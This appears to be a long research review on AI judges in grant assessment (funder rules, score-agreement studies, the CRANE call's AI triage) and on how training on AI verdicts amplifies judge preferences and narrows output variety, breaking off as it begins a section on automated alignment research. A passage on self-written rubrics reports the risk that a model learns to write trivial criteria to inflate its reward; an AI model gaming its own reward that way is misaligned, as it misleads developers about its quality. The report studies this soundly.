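Officially, no AI judge took part in any of these decisions at NIH. In 2023 the agency prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, according to the summary of funders' rules in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues. NSF's narrower notice from the same year bars reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools the agency has not approved. Guidance from the European Research Council (ERC), dated March 2026, requires reviewers to keep proposals strictly confidential and not to delegate their judgement to AI.

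Applicants have more freedom to use AI. NSF holds them responsible for accuracy and originality and encourages them to disclose AI use. NIH is stricter. It announced in July 2025 that it would not count applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work. Most of the proposals that Qian and colleagues studied predate that announcement.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in UK policy. Applicants may use AI to brainstorm, structure and edit, but reviewers may not use it at all. The policy *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets the national funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), bar researchers from applying, even indefinitely, for misconduct involving generative AI.

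Under NIH's rules, AI can help write proposals, but people must judge them. Some reviewers no doubt break the rule, but the advantage for AI-assisted proposals doesn't depend on that. Human panels may like polished prose, and they had a reputation for preferring safe projects long before ChatGPT. If these preferences explain the advantage, enforcing the ban on AI reviewers more strictly would do little to reduce it.

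### When AI reviewers score research plans

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested what might happen if AI judged proposals too. Experts supplied a title, background and goal for each of eight projects in physics and astronomy. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc in the field wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from the same material. The researchers had ChatGPT correct typos and grammar in the human plans to hide obvious clues that a human wrote them.

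Four senior researchers and two AI reviewers scored all 32 plans without knowing who had written them, giving each a mark from 1 to 5 for clarity, methods, resource planning, and feasibility. The team also tried a smaller AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Reviewer | Mean score, AI plans | Mean score, human plans | Lead of AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.51 | 3.52 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 | 0.88 |
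| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 4.41 | 3.47 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.24 | 3.72 | 0.52 |

The AI reviewers gave the human plans about the same marks as people did, and gave higher marks than people did only to the AI plans. A lead of 0.9 points is large compared with the other differences between plans, at one and a half standard deviations or more. In the selection model, a bonus that big would give AI-written entries over 95% of the wins in the first round.

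The AI reviewers favored the AI plans most strongly on presentation. The two main AI reviewers scored the AI plans 1.2 points higher on average for clarity and structure, while people scored them 0.1 higher. The AI reviewers also favored the AI plans on the science, scoring them 0.7 points higher for choice of methods, where people scored the human plans 0.3 higher.

One explanation is that the AI reviewers applied the scoring criteria more literally. The top mark for resources required a precise list of data, software and computing needs, and the top mark for feasibility required the plan to address risks. According to the AI reviewers, the AI plans typically included exhaustive lists of tools and a standard step for reducing risk. The human reviewers often suspected that a plan was AI-written when it listed irrelevant methods and tools or gave an unrealistic timeline. An AI reviewer that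 checks a plan against each criterion will reward a long list of tools even if the project doesn't need them all.

Reviewers showed no sign of favouring plans from their own developer's models. Claude and ChatGPT both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest scores. After adjusting for the scores both reviewers gave each writer, they rated plans from their own developer's models only about 0.06 points higher, though two reviewers are too few to measure this well. As with product descriptions, switching to a rival's model would leave most of the preference in place.

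Both main AI reviewers also correctly identified every plan as human-written or AI-written, while people were right about 72% of the human plans and 79% of the AI ones. The AI reviewers still scored the AI plans higher, whereas reviewers in the disclosure experiment by Leysen and colleagues marked down papers that declared an AI author. However, recognising AI authorship probably doesn't drive the preference. Sonnet 4.6 failed to recognise a third of the AI plans and still preferred AI plans overall, and the preference was just as strong in a run where the AI scored every plan before guessing who wrote it.

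### How far to trust the physics study

Eight projects is a small sample, but the AI reviewers preferred the AI plans in all eight, which would happen less than 1% of the time if they had no preference. The human comparison is less reliable because the four human reviewers were authors of the study, often disagreed with one another, and could frequently tell which plans AI had written.

The format may also have exaggerated the effect. The plans were far shorter than real proposals, with under 300 words on methods, leaving little room for the detail an expert can add. The AI reviewers also read all 32 plans together, including four versions of each project, which real funders don't receive. Three of the four were written by AI and probably resembled one another, so the human plan stood out.

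Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.95 between the human panel's score for each human plan and the AI plans' lead over it. They conclude that AI did best where the human plan was weak. There is something in this, since people gave one unusually thin human plan only 2.4 out of 5. But much of the correlation is built in, because the human plan's score is on both sides. One variable is that score, and the other is the AI score minus it. Even if the two sets of scores were unrelated, the correlation would be

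r = −s_H / √(s_H² + s_A²)

where s_H is the standard deviation of the human plans' scores across projects and s_A is that of the average AI scores. The human plans had a standard deviation of 0.59. For the average of the three AI plans it was probably between 0.27 and 0.47, judging by the spread for each AI writer. That gives an r between −0.91 and −0.78 with no real relationship at all, so −0.95 is much less striking than it looks.

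People came up with all the ideas in this experiment, and every version of a project contained the same ideas. The experiment therefore shows which write-up of a project an AI reviewer prefers, but it doesn't show which projects the reviewer prefers.

### How closely AI scores match experts' scores

A biased AI reviewer might still be useful if its scores were otherwise accurate. In the largest test, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six open models score 2,267 applications, all from 2023, to the UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The models ran in a secure environment without internet access, which ruled out the strongest commercial models.

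The best model was Gemma 3 27B, with each application's score averaged over ten runs with slightly different prompts. The table compares it with the experts, using rank correlations averaged over four funding calls. Reviewers assess individual applications, and panellists then compare the shortlisted ones.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| AI and the average reviewer score | 0.26 |
| AI and one reviewer | 0.19 |
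| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
| AI and the average panellist score | 0.17 |
| AI and one panellist | 0.14 |
| One panellist and another | 0.38 |

The AI did only slightly worse than a human reviewer at predicting another reviewer's score, mainly because human reviewers agree so little. Panellists agreed with one another much more, but they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so their judgements were not independent and aren't a fair standard for the AI. The AI was also given only the sections on vision and approach, with nothing on the team's track record or the budget.

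Thelwall and colleagues calculate from the results that, given two applications, the AI would pick the one experts rated higher in 57% to 61% of pairs, depending on the funding call and the group of experts. A coin toss would do so in 50%.

Letting AI reject half of a funder's applications is far riskier than letting it reject a tenth. Suppose AI scores and average reviewer scores both follow bell curves, with a rank correlation of 0.26. If the AI rejects the bottom half, it will throw out about 31% of the applications that reviewers would have placed in their top tenth, compared with 50% if applications were rejected at random. If it rejects only the bottom tenth, it will lose about 3% or 4% of them, compared with 10% at random. Reviewers make mistakes too, so not all of these losses are errors.

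Gemma's average scores also varied less than the reviewers' scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on the reviewers' 1-to-6 scale, compared with more than 0.8. A bonus of a third of a point for AI-style writing would therefore outweigh many of the differences in merit reflected in Gemma's scores.

A study of older proposals found similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), Sandström and Thelwall had language models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which no language model could have helped to write. The models' overall scores correlated more strongly with one another (0.34) than with the reviewers' scores (0.22). Noise in the human scores may explain some of the difference, but the gap also fits wider evidence that AI judges share preferences that people don't have.

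The evidence is more favourable for specialised decisions. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of applications to use equipment at a physics facility, where correlations between AI and expert scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and the tool. They think AI could help identify the weakest applications, replace one of several reviewers, or serve as an alternative to the lotteries that some funders use. They also warn that applicants may start writing for AI instead of for experts. According to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, UKRI is funding further tests of AI as a triager, a third reviewer, a summariser of reviews and a scorer of individual criteria. Francesco Osborne, one of the study's authors, leads the project.

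### Flaws that AI reviewers miss

To find out which weaknesses an AI reviewer notices, which correlations can't show, Thorne and colleagues damaged six real EPSRC proposals in 42 ways and checked whether AI reviews criticised the damage. They used one small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, in three set-ups. In the first, it reviewed the whole proposal at once. In the second, it reviewed groups of sections separately. In the third, it wrote reviews as five characters, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, and then combined the reviews.

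Across all three, the reviews caught about 21% of the flaws. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often they clearly identified each kind.

| What was wrong | Example | Clearly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | The call asks for something the proposal lacks | 41% |
| Budget | Inflated costs or no justification | 29% |
| Timeline | Unrealistically compressed tasks | 21% |
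| Impact | Irrelevant partners | 14% |
| Team | Key people removed | 8% |
| Clarity | Vague methods or unexplained acronyms | 6% |

Reviewing section by section worked best, with a detection score of 0.29 compared with 0.17 for each of the other set-ups. Its scores were also more consistent, with about half of their variation reflecting differences between versions of proposals and the rest noise between repeated runs. When the model read the whole proposal at once, only 14% of the variation reflected such differences, so whether a proposal cleared a threshold could depend heavily on which run the funder used. The set-up with five characters took much more computing time and did no better.

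The model probably missed unclear writing because language models are good at filling gaps. A human reader would stop at an undefined acronym, but the model infers a meaning and carries on. Experienced human reviewers had named clarity as a concern when they read the original proposals, so their priorities do differ from the model's.

These figures don't show that people would do better overall, because no human reviewers looked for the same 42 flaws. Some of the flaws were deliberately artificial, and the model was small. The AAAI conference's more elaborate system did much better with flaws planted in research papers, though both the flaws and the kind of document were different. The high figure for fit with the call also needs care, because the researchers had altered the call and not the proposal. They suspect that models detect odd changes to calls because their training data included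 many similar documents.

The comments the AI did make were largely valid and seldom contradicted the human reviewers. But they concentrated on compliance issues such as data protection and environmental sustainability, where experienced reviewers were more likely to say the arrangements were adequate and move on. This resembles the literal use of criteria in the physics study.

### The CRANE call

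Funders are under pressure to automate before these problems are solved. Thorne and colleagues cite figures showing that competitive applications to UKRI have nearly doubled since 2017, while the share funded has fallen from 36% to 19%. James Wilsdon, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'*, expects AI agents to increase applications further and reviewers to use the same agents.

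CRANE, an EPSRC-funded British network for cyber-security research, offered about £580,000 in June 2026 for small projects of up to £50,000 each. In its call for proposals (CRANE, 2026), it told applicants they could use AI to write their proposals and that it might use AI in the "initial assessment". Reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and a panel would make the final ranking.

The AI then rejected half of the proposals before any person had read them, as Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After academics objected, CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications, according to the magazine's October 5 article, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

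CRANE's wording did give some warning, but its safeguards protected only the proposals that survived. A panel cannot correct the ranking of a proposal it never sees, and no reviewer is accountable for a review that no person wrote. By contrast, the Spanish foundation La Caixa uses language models to find proposals that are unlikely to succeed, then has people check them quickly before rejecting them, according to Thelwall and colleagues.

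Nobody has published CRANE's error rate, and the UK scoring study used different models on different applications, so its estimate of 31% doesn't directly apply to CRANE. The second review could provide a better estimate. If people score the rejected half without knowing the AI's decisions, CRANE could count how many good proposals it nearly lost. It could also check whether the AI favoured proposals with signs of AI writing.

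For a few weeks, applicants to the CRANE call could use AI to write their proposals, and AI selected which of them reached the panel. This was only one round, so it is unknown whether applicants would have changed their next proposals to suit the AI, and CRANE's reversal makes it less likely that anyone will find out there. UKRI has meanwhile promised to keep human judgement central in its own reforms of grant assessment.

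### Which research would gain or lose

No study has compared the research a funder supported before and after it adopted AI judges, so any claim about which research would gain or lose funding is an inference from the evidence above.

Applicants who write without AI would probably be the first to lose out. In the physics study, AI judges scored their plans almost a point lower on a five-point scale than AI-written ones, although human reviewers thought them just as good. Most of these applicants could avoid the penalty by using AI themselves, so it should affect fewer people as AI use spreads. Researchers with good ideas and weak writing would gain, and so might those working in a second language, though human panels can already give them some of that benefit.

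Projects that visibly fit the funding call would also gain. AI reviewers noticed a poor fit with the call more often than any other flaw, and they seem to reward proposals that address every criterion. Applicants would respond by adding paragraphs on the criteria they had missed, which is harmless, or by choosing projects that fit the call more closely, which could sometimes do harm.

Strong teams might lose some of their advantage under AI review. If an AI reviewer rarely detects that key people are missing from a proposal, having them probably adds little to the score. That could help early-career researchers, who have shorter track records, but also applicants who promise work they can't do.

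Research that cannot yet look ready would suffer most. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a study of AI-driven news in a language with few speakers, which has no established data set or measure of success, with a study of a popular English-language system that has both. A sensible human panel could call the second more feasible. But if reviewers keep favoring the readier project, the first language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. An AI judge that deducts marks for every missing data set, tool and milestone would probably make this worse, and would do so more consistently than a changing group of people. Applicants can't fix this with better wording, because they can't honestly list data that don't exist.

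Research on new problems may suffer for a similar reason. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that human experts might be more open than AI to an emerging challenge, such as a new virus, and more willing to consider the long-term health of a field. They did not test this, and current models that can search the web may know more about recent developments than the models in their study.

AI judges may still treat unusual ideas fairly. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues kept the ideas fixed, and Thelwall and colleagues did not analyse whether the AI's errors fell more heavily on unusual proposals. If AI judges only prefer a certain style of presentation, the resulting loss of quality should fade once everyone uses that style. If they also prefer familiar projects, they would reinforce the association that Qian and colleagues found between AI-assisted writing and past awards. Each year's winners would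 then become the standard for the next, and researchers with unfamiliar projects would have to change the projects themselves to compete.

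## What happens when AI verdicts train the next model?

When a developer trains a model on AI verdicts, the model learns the judge's preferences, and a slight preference can in principle turn into something the model does almost every time. Researchers have measured a large loss of variety in the output of trained models. It is less clear how much of this loss comes from AI judges, because human raters share some of the same preferences and other stages of training also reduce variety.

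### How the training works

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has four steps:

1. A model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. An AI judge picks the better answer, using written principles.
3. A reward model learns from many such picks to give any answer a score.
4. The developer trains the first model to write higher-scoring answers while staying close to how it wrote before.

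In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, people pick the preferred answer in step 2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the idea in 2022 as Constitutional AI. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, their model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using a constitution, a list of principles written by people, and an AI judge then compared pairs of new answers. In 2023 Lee and colleagues had an off-the-shelf language model label the pairs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they also tried a version in which the judge scored answers directly during training.

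Much recent work replaces the single verdict with a checklist, or rubric. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a language model breaks each request into criteria, a judge answers "yes", "part" or "no" for each one, and the weighted total becomes the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model that learned from the median scores of several leading models. AI verdicts also appear in the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The DPO stage for its chat version used about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

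### How a slight preference grows

The reward model usually assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends on their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the rewards matters. If A wins with probability P, the gap is ln(P / (1 − P)).

Step 4 then looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero if nothing has changed. β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its starting point. At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

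new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a judge picks one style 60% of the time between equally good answers. The reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the model used that style half the time before training, training raises the odds of that style from 1 to 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, the model ends up using the style 60% of the time, matching the judge. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model uses the style 98% of the time.

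| β | Final share if the judge picks the style 51% of the time | Final share if the judge picks it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% |

A judge with only a slight preference can therefore still produce a model with a fixed habit. The values of β are meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

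A judge's preference for one style can also override quality. Suppose the answer in the less favoured style is better, and would win 55% of comparisons if style didn't matter. That advantage is 0.20, smaller than the 0.41 advantage for style. At β = 0.1, the optimal model still gives the worse answer 89% of the time. But if the model can write the better answer in the favoured style, it loses only variety. Grant applicants can likewise adopt a judge's favoured wording and lose only variety, but if the judge favours a kind of project, better projects may be rejected.

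Two papers seem to disagree about whether the penalty prevents this narrowing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that any answer that starts with some probability keeps some, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training objective itself produces collapse when β is low. The mathematics is the same in both papers; they differ in what they count as collapse. An answer with a probability of one in a billion has not disappeared by the first paper's standard, but users will almost never see it, so the second paper's description is more useful in practice.

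Real training usually stops well short of the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that under idealised training the log-odds between two outcomes change linearly as training proceeds, so a small gap in reward needs a lot of training to have its full effect. Developers also stop early when results get worse. In a demonstration from *Autorubric* (2026), the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third and then fell, and the researchers reported results for the model from halfway through the run. Each update also has to work for many unrelated requests, so a model rarely changes one trait alone.

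Sometimes only the length of training limits how far a model drifts from its starting point. The last stage of Olmo 3's training used no KL penalty, although its rewards came from automatic checks rather than a judge's preferences.

### Do a judge's preferences reach the model?

The formula assumes that the model learns whatever the judge favours. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a related possibility, that a judge favours a model because the model learned from the judge's own writing.

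GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests. Researchers then fine-tuned copies of a small model, training each copy to imitate the answers of one of the three, its teacher. These copies, or students, differed only in their teacher. The three teachers then judged the students' answers to new questions.

In one test, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's 55.1% of the time, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student only 36.8% of the time. GPT-4o's figure for its own student was 20% above the two judges' average of about 46%. Gemini's figure for its own student was 17% above the corresponding average. The preference leakage score of 18.4% is the mean of those two relative increases, not a gap in percentage points.

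For students based on Mistral 7B, the score averaged 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini over two sets of questions, and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini. It was about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The score measures how far two judges disagree, so it cannot detect a preference they share, and the near-zero result doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama were fair.

Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the connection between the judges and the students, using only the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

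| What the student learned from | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Answers by a model that had learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Answers by a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| Answers by a more distant relative | 2.8% |
| The judge's verdicts, through DPO | 5.2% |
| A few of the judge's answers, shown as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

A judge's taste barely weakened over two generations of imitation. But the row on verdicts is the closest to RLAIF, and its score is less than a quarter of that for imitation. From a verdict, the student learns only which of two answers to favour, whereas imitation gives it hundreds of words to copy. The experiment covered one small student and one round of DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Reinforcement learning collects new verdicts on the model's latest answers, so it could pass on more of the judge's taste.

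Style seems to account for much of the leakage. The judges performed close to chance at identifying their own students' answers, yet a simple classifier could tell which of three teachers a student had learned from with 82% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic cues while keeping the content, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

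Leakage can inflate measured progress. If a developer fine-tunes a model on GPT-4o's answers and then uses GPT-4o to evaluate the result, part of the measured gain may reflect the model's resemblance to the judge. The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, and there was no threshold below which it vanished.

### When a model judges its own answers

Some developers have a model judge its own answers during training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0, about the same as the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taking the majority of six votes raised its score to 89.6. Voting removes random mistakes, but not a bias that affects all six votes.

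*AudioRSI* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about sound. The model writes several chains of reasoning for each question, and a copy of the same model compares them in pairs. Each chain earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over its comparisons. The model also gets a separate reward for a correct final answer, which keeps accuracy in the training goal whatever the judge prefers. That safeguard isn't available for essays and grant proposals, which have no single correct answer to reward.

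Self-preference may matter less when a model judges only its own answers, because an equal bonus for every answer raises all the scores without changing their ranking. A bias towards familiar text is more of a problem because it favours the model's usual answers over its unusual ones. Training on those verdicts makes the usual answers more common, and the updated model then becomes the next judge.

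A model that also writes the marking criteria can raise its score more easily, by making the criteria easy to meet. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes criteria for each request before answering it. The researchers warn that it could learn to write a few trivial criteria that any answer would meet, and they also reward it for meeting criteria from an outside source. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by having the newly trained model research and write the criteria for its own further training.

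### Retraining on selected answers

Judges can also shape a model without a reward model. People or AI judges pick the outputs they like, those outputs spread online or enter a data set, and the next model learns to imitate them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved that this has much the same effect as preference training (*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, 2024).

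In their model, each round draws K outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to e^reward. The next model learns the distribution of the picks. As K becomes very large, one round multiplies the probability of each output by e^reward and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds the result is

probability after t rounds ∝ starting probability × exp(t × reward)

This is the RLHF solution with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of copying selected outputs therefore have the same effect as preference training with β = 0.1, even though no round uses a penalty or an explicit reward. As the number of rounds grows, the average reward approaches its maximum and the differences in reward between outputs shrink to zero.

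The table applies this to the judge that picks one style 60% of the time. The columns for pairs use K = 2, so an old share of p becomes a new share of 1.2p − 0.2p².

| Rounds | Picks from very many outputs | Picks from pairs | Picks from pairs, mixed half and half with original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 3 | 77% | 65% | 54% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 55% |

Including original data in each round limits how far the style spreads. If every round includes as much original data as selected output, the style settles at 55%. With only 10% original data, it settles at 79%. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the model stays within a bounded distance of the best fit to the original data while its average reward still rises.

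The theorem assumes that the model can learn any distribution perfectly and that the judge's preferences never change. Ferbach and colleagues tested it on simple artificial data and small images, not on text. In a later test with small images, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that repeated selection produced more and more aeroplanes, the favoured category. Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from malicious selection of outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption of fixed preferences and finds that they can drift along with the model, which is closer to what happens when a model judges itself.

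Model collapse is a different problem, which arises when each model learns from the previous one's outputs without any selection. Sampling errors accumulate, and rare kinds of content disappear. This process has no preferred direction, like the accidental loss of rare approaches from a pool of submissions. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "model collapse" for several things, from a loss of diversity to a model that no longer works.

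Selection favours outputs the judge scores highly, so scores keep rising as variety falls. A developer who watches only those scores may notice ordinary model collapse but miss the narrowing that selection causes.

### How much variety training removes

The best measurements come from Olmo 3, because its developers released the model at every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues had 13 versions of it write 16 answers to each request across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table follows two versions, Think, which reasons before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The figures give the variety of their answers as a percentage of the base model's.

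| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| DPO on preferred and rejected answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Preference training caused Instruct to lose a substantial amount of variety and Think to lose very little. The AI judge may explain the difference, because GPT-judged pairs appeared only in Instruct's DPO data. Another possible explanation is that Think had much less variety left to lose, having already lost most of it by imitating answers from just two other models. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

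Other work attributes more of the loss of diversity to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in one truthfulness test, all the answers meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can make output either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. So the Olmo result for Think probably reflects its narrow set of teachers, not an unavoidable effect of fine-tuning.

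Training removes wrong answers, so some of the lost variety was worthless. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

The loss of variety was clearer in stories. Sixteen stories by the base model had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones, while sixteen by either trained model were equivalent to about 2.6. An AI judge nevertheless preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Like the writers in the Doshi and Hauser experiment, the models produced better individual stories but a less varied collection. Think also used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model, so the repetition would be hard to spot from its vocabulary.

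A model whose outputs vary little also gives later judges less to select from. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, warns that reinforcement learning stalls once a model keeps producing versions of the same solution.

### People also prefer typical text

Human raters also create this pressure. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they, like AI judges, favour familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias.

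In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the answer they rated more helpful tended to be the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

This matters because training amplifies it. If the reward is an answer's quality plus w × ln(old probability), where w is the strength of the typicality bias, the solution becomes

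new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + w/β) × exp(quality / β)

Suppose a model has two equally good jokes and tells one of them 80% of the time. If w equals β, the exponent is 2, and the model ends up telling that joke 94% of the time. This happens even though the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly. The bias that Zhang and colleagues measured can't directly replace w, because they measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

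Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more probable answer may be clearer or better organised, and a rater would be right to reward that. The result is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so.

GPT-4 showed a similar tendency. In a data set it had labelled, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 58% to 60% of pairs, compared with 56% to 61% in one human-rated set and 52% to 56% in another. The comparison is rough because the pairs were not matched for quality, but there is no sign that replacing human raters with an AI judge introduced or removed the bias.

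Most users ask for one answer and get the typical one, but the untypical answers may still be in the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five responses with their probabilities instead of one response, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this prompt did no better than asking for many answers at once, so the stated probabilities may add little. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, but they tested switching off Think's reasoning, not asking for several answers together.

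### The case for AI feedback

AI feedback became popular because it works well on the measures developers usually care about. Lee and colleagues reported that it matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says early studies found benchmark results similar to or better than those from human feedback. Those comparisons concern average quality, and a method can match human feedback on average quality while narrowing the range of answers.

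AI verdicts are very cheap to use in training. In the Autorubric demonstration, the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. After training, the model met every criterion on 30 of 81 test requests, up from 21. Its answers also became a third shorter on average, so it had not learned to win by padding them. The gain is uncertain because the researchers used those same 81 requests to choose the best of ten saved versions of the model. A check with a different judge was inconclusive.

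Explicit principles are a more lasting advantage. A developer can publish a constitution, and critics can object to a particular line in it, whereas the reasons behind thousands of raters' choices are mostly hidden. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats this as the main difference from human ranking, since the AI's feedback is based on a document written by humans. Principles can also shape a model without any verdicts. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training Claude on AI-written documents about its constitution, or on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved its alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Still, no list of principles settles every comparison, and when two answers satisfy the principles equally, the choice depends on the judge's taste.

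A consistent AI judge gives a clear training signal with fewer labels, but the next model also learns the judge's consistent mistakes. Human raters' mistakes partly cancel out if they are unrelated.

Training on human ratings also reduces variety, even when the raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer one style and 40% prefer the other, a single reward model learns the same reward gap, ln 1.5, as it would from an AI judge that picks the first style 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal model then produces the majority's preferred style 98% of the time. The training objective causes this amplification, so returning to human raters would change which traits the model learns but would not stop it from exaggerating them.

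### How this differs from the loop through authors

Training repeats the loop much faster than yearly funding rounds do. The Autorubric run alone went through 50 cycles of writing, judging and updating.

Training on AI verdicts also changes the model that writes the drafts. A model that learns to avoid hedging changes the drafts of everyone who uses it, whereas an author who learns this changes only their own papers. Authors may also resist the pressure because they take pride in their work or know something the judge doesn't. In a model, the only things that limit the change are its other training rewards and whatever keeps it close to its starting point.

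The two loops can strengthen each other. If developers train several models on verdicts from the same few judges, those models should come to write similarly, and perhaps to judge similarly. This might partly explain why AI judges from different companies have such similar preferences, though no experiment has isolated this cause. Applicants who use such models would then, without trying to, submit text that suits the funder's AI judge.

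Training is easier to reverse, however. A developer can keep the original data, compare the new model with the old one, and restart from an earlier version if the range of answers has narrowed too far. A funder that finds its applicants have drifted towards safe projects cannot return the research community to an earlier state.

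## Can AI judges select good alignment research done by AI?

Automated systems can find methods that make AI models safer when a test measures how well each method works. But when language models have to choose which project to try based only on proposals, most agree with experienced researchers about as often as they would by guessing. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, requires both testing methods and judging proposals. Developers have begun to automate this research, so weak judging could make later models less safe.

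### How an automated alignment pipeline works

An automated alignment pipeline starts with a problem, such as a model that deceives its users. AI agents propose ways to fix it, write the code, train a model with each method and measure the result. They then build on whatever worked best and repeat the cycle until the time or computing budget runs out. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built agents like this to study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

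Before there are any results, a person or a model also has to choose which problems to work on and which ideas to try, because computing time is limited. Like a grant panel, they must judge how promising each option is.

Some researchers want to automate far more than this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticises a plan in which agents would help build the safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe) for each new generation of agents. Once agents outperformed people at every relevant task, they would take over the main responsibility for research. Bad judging would then affect the decision on whether the next judge is safe to use.

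### Selection by measured result

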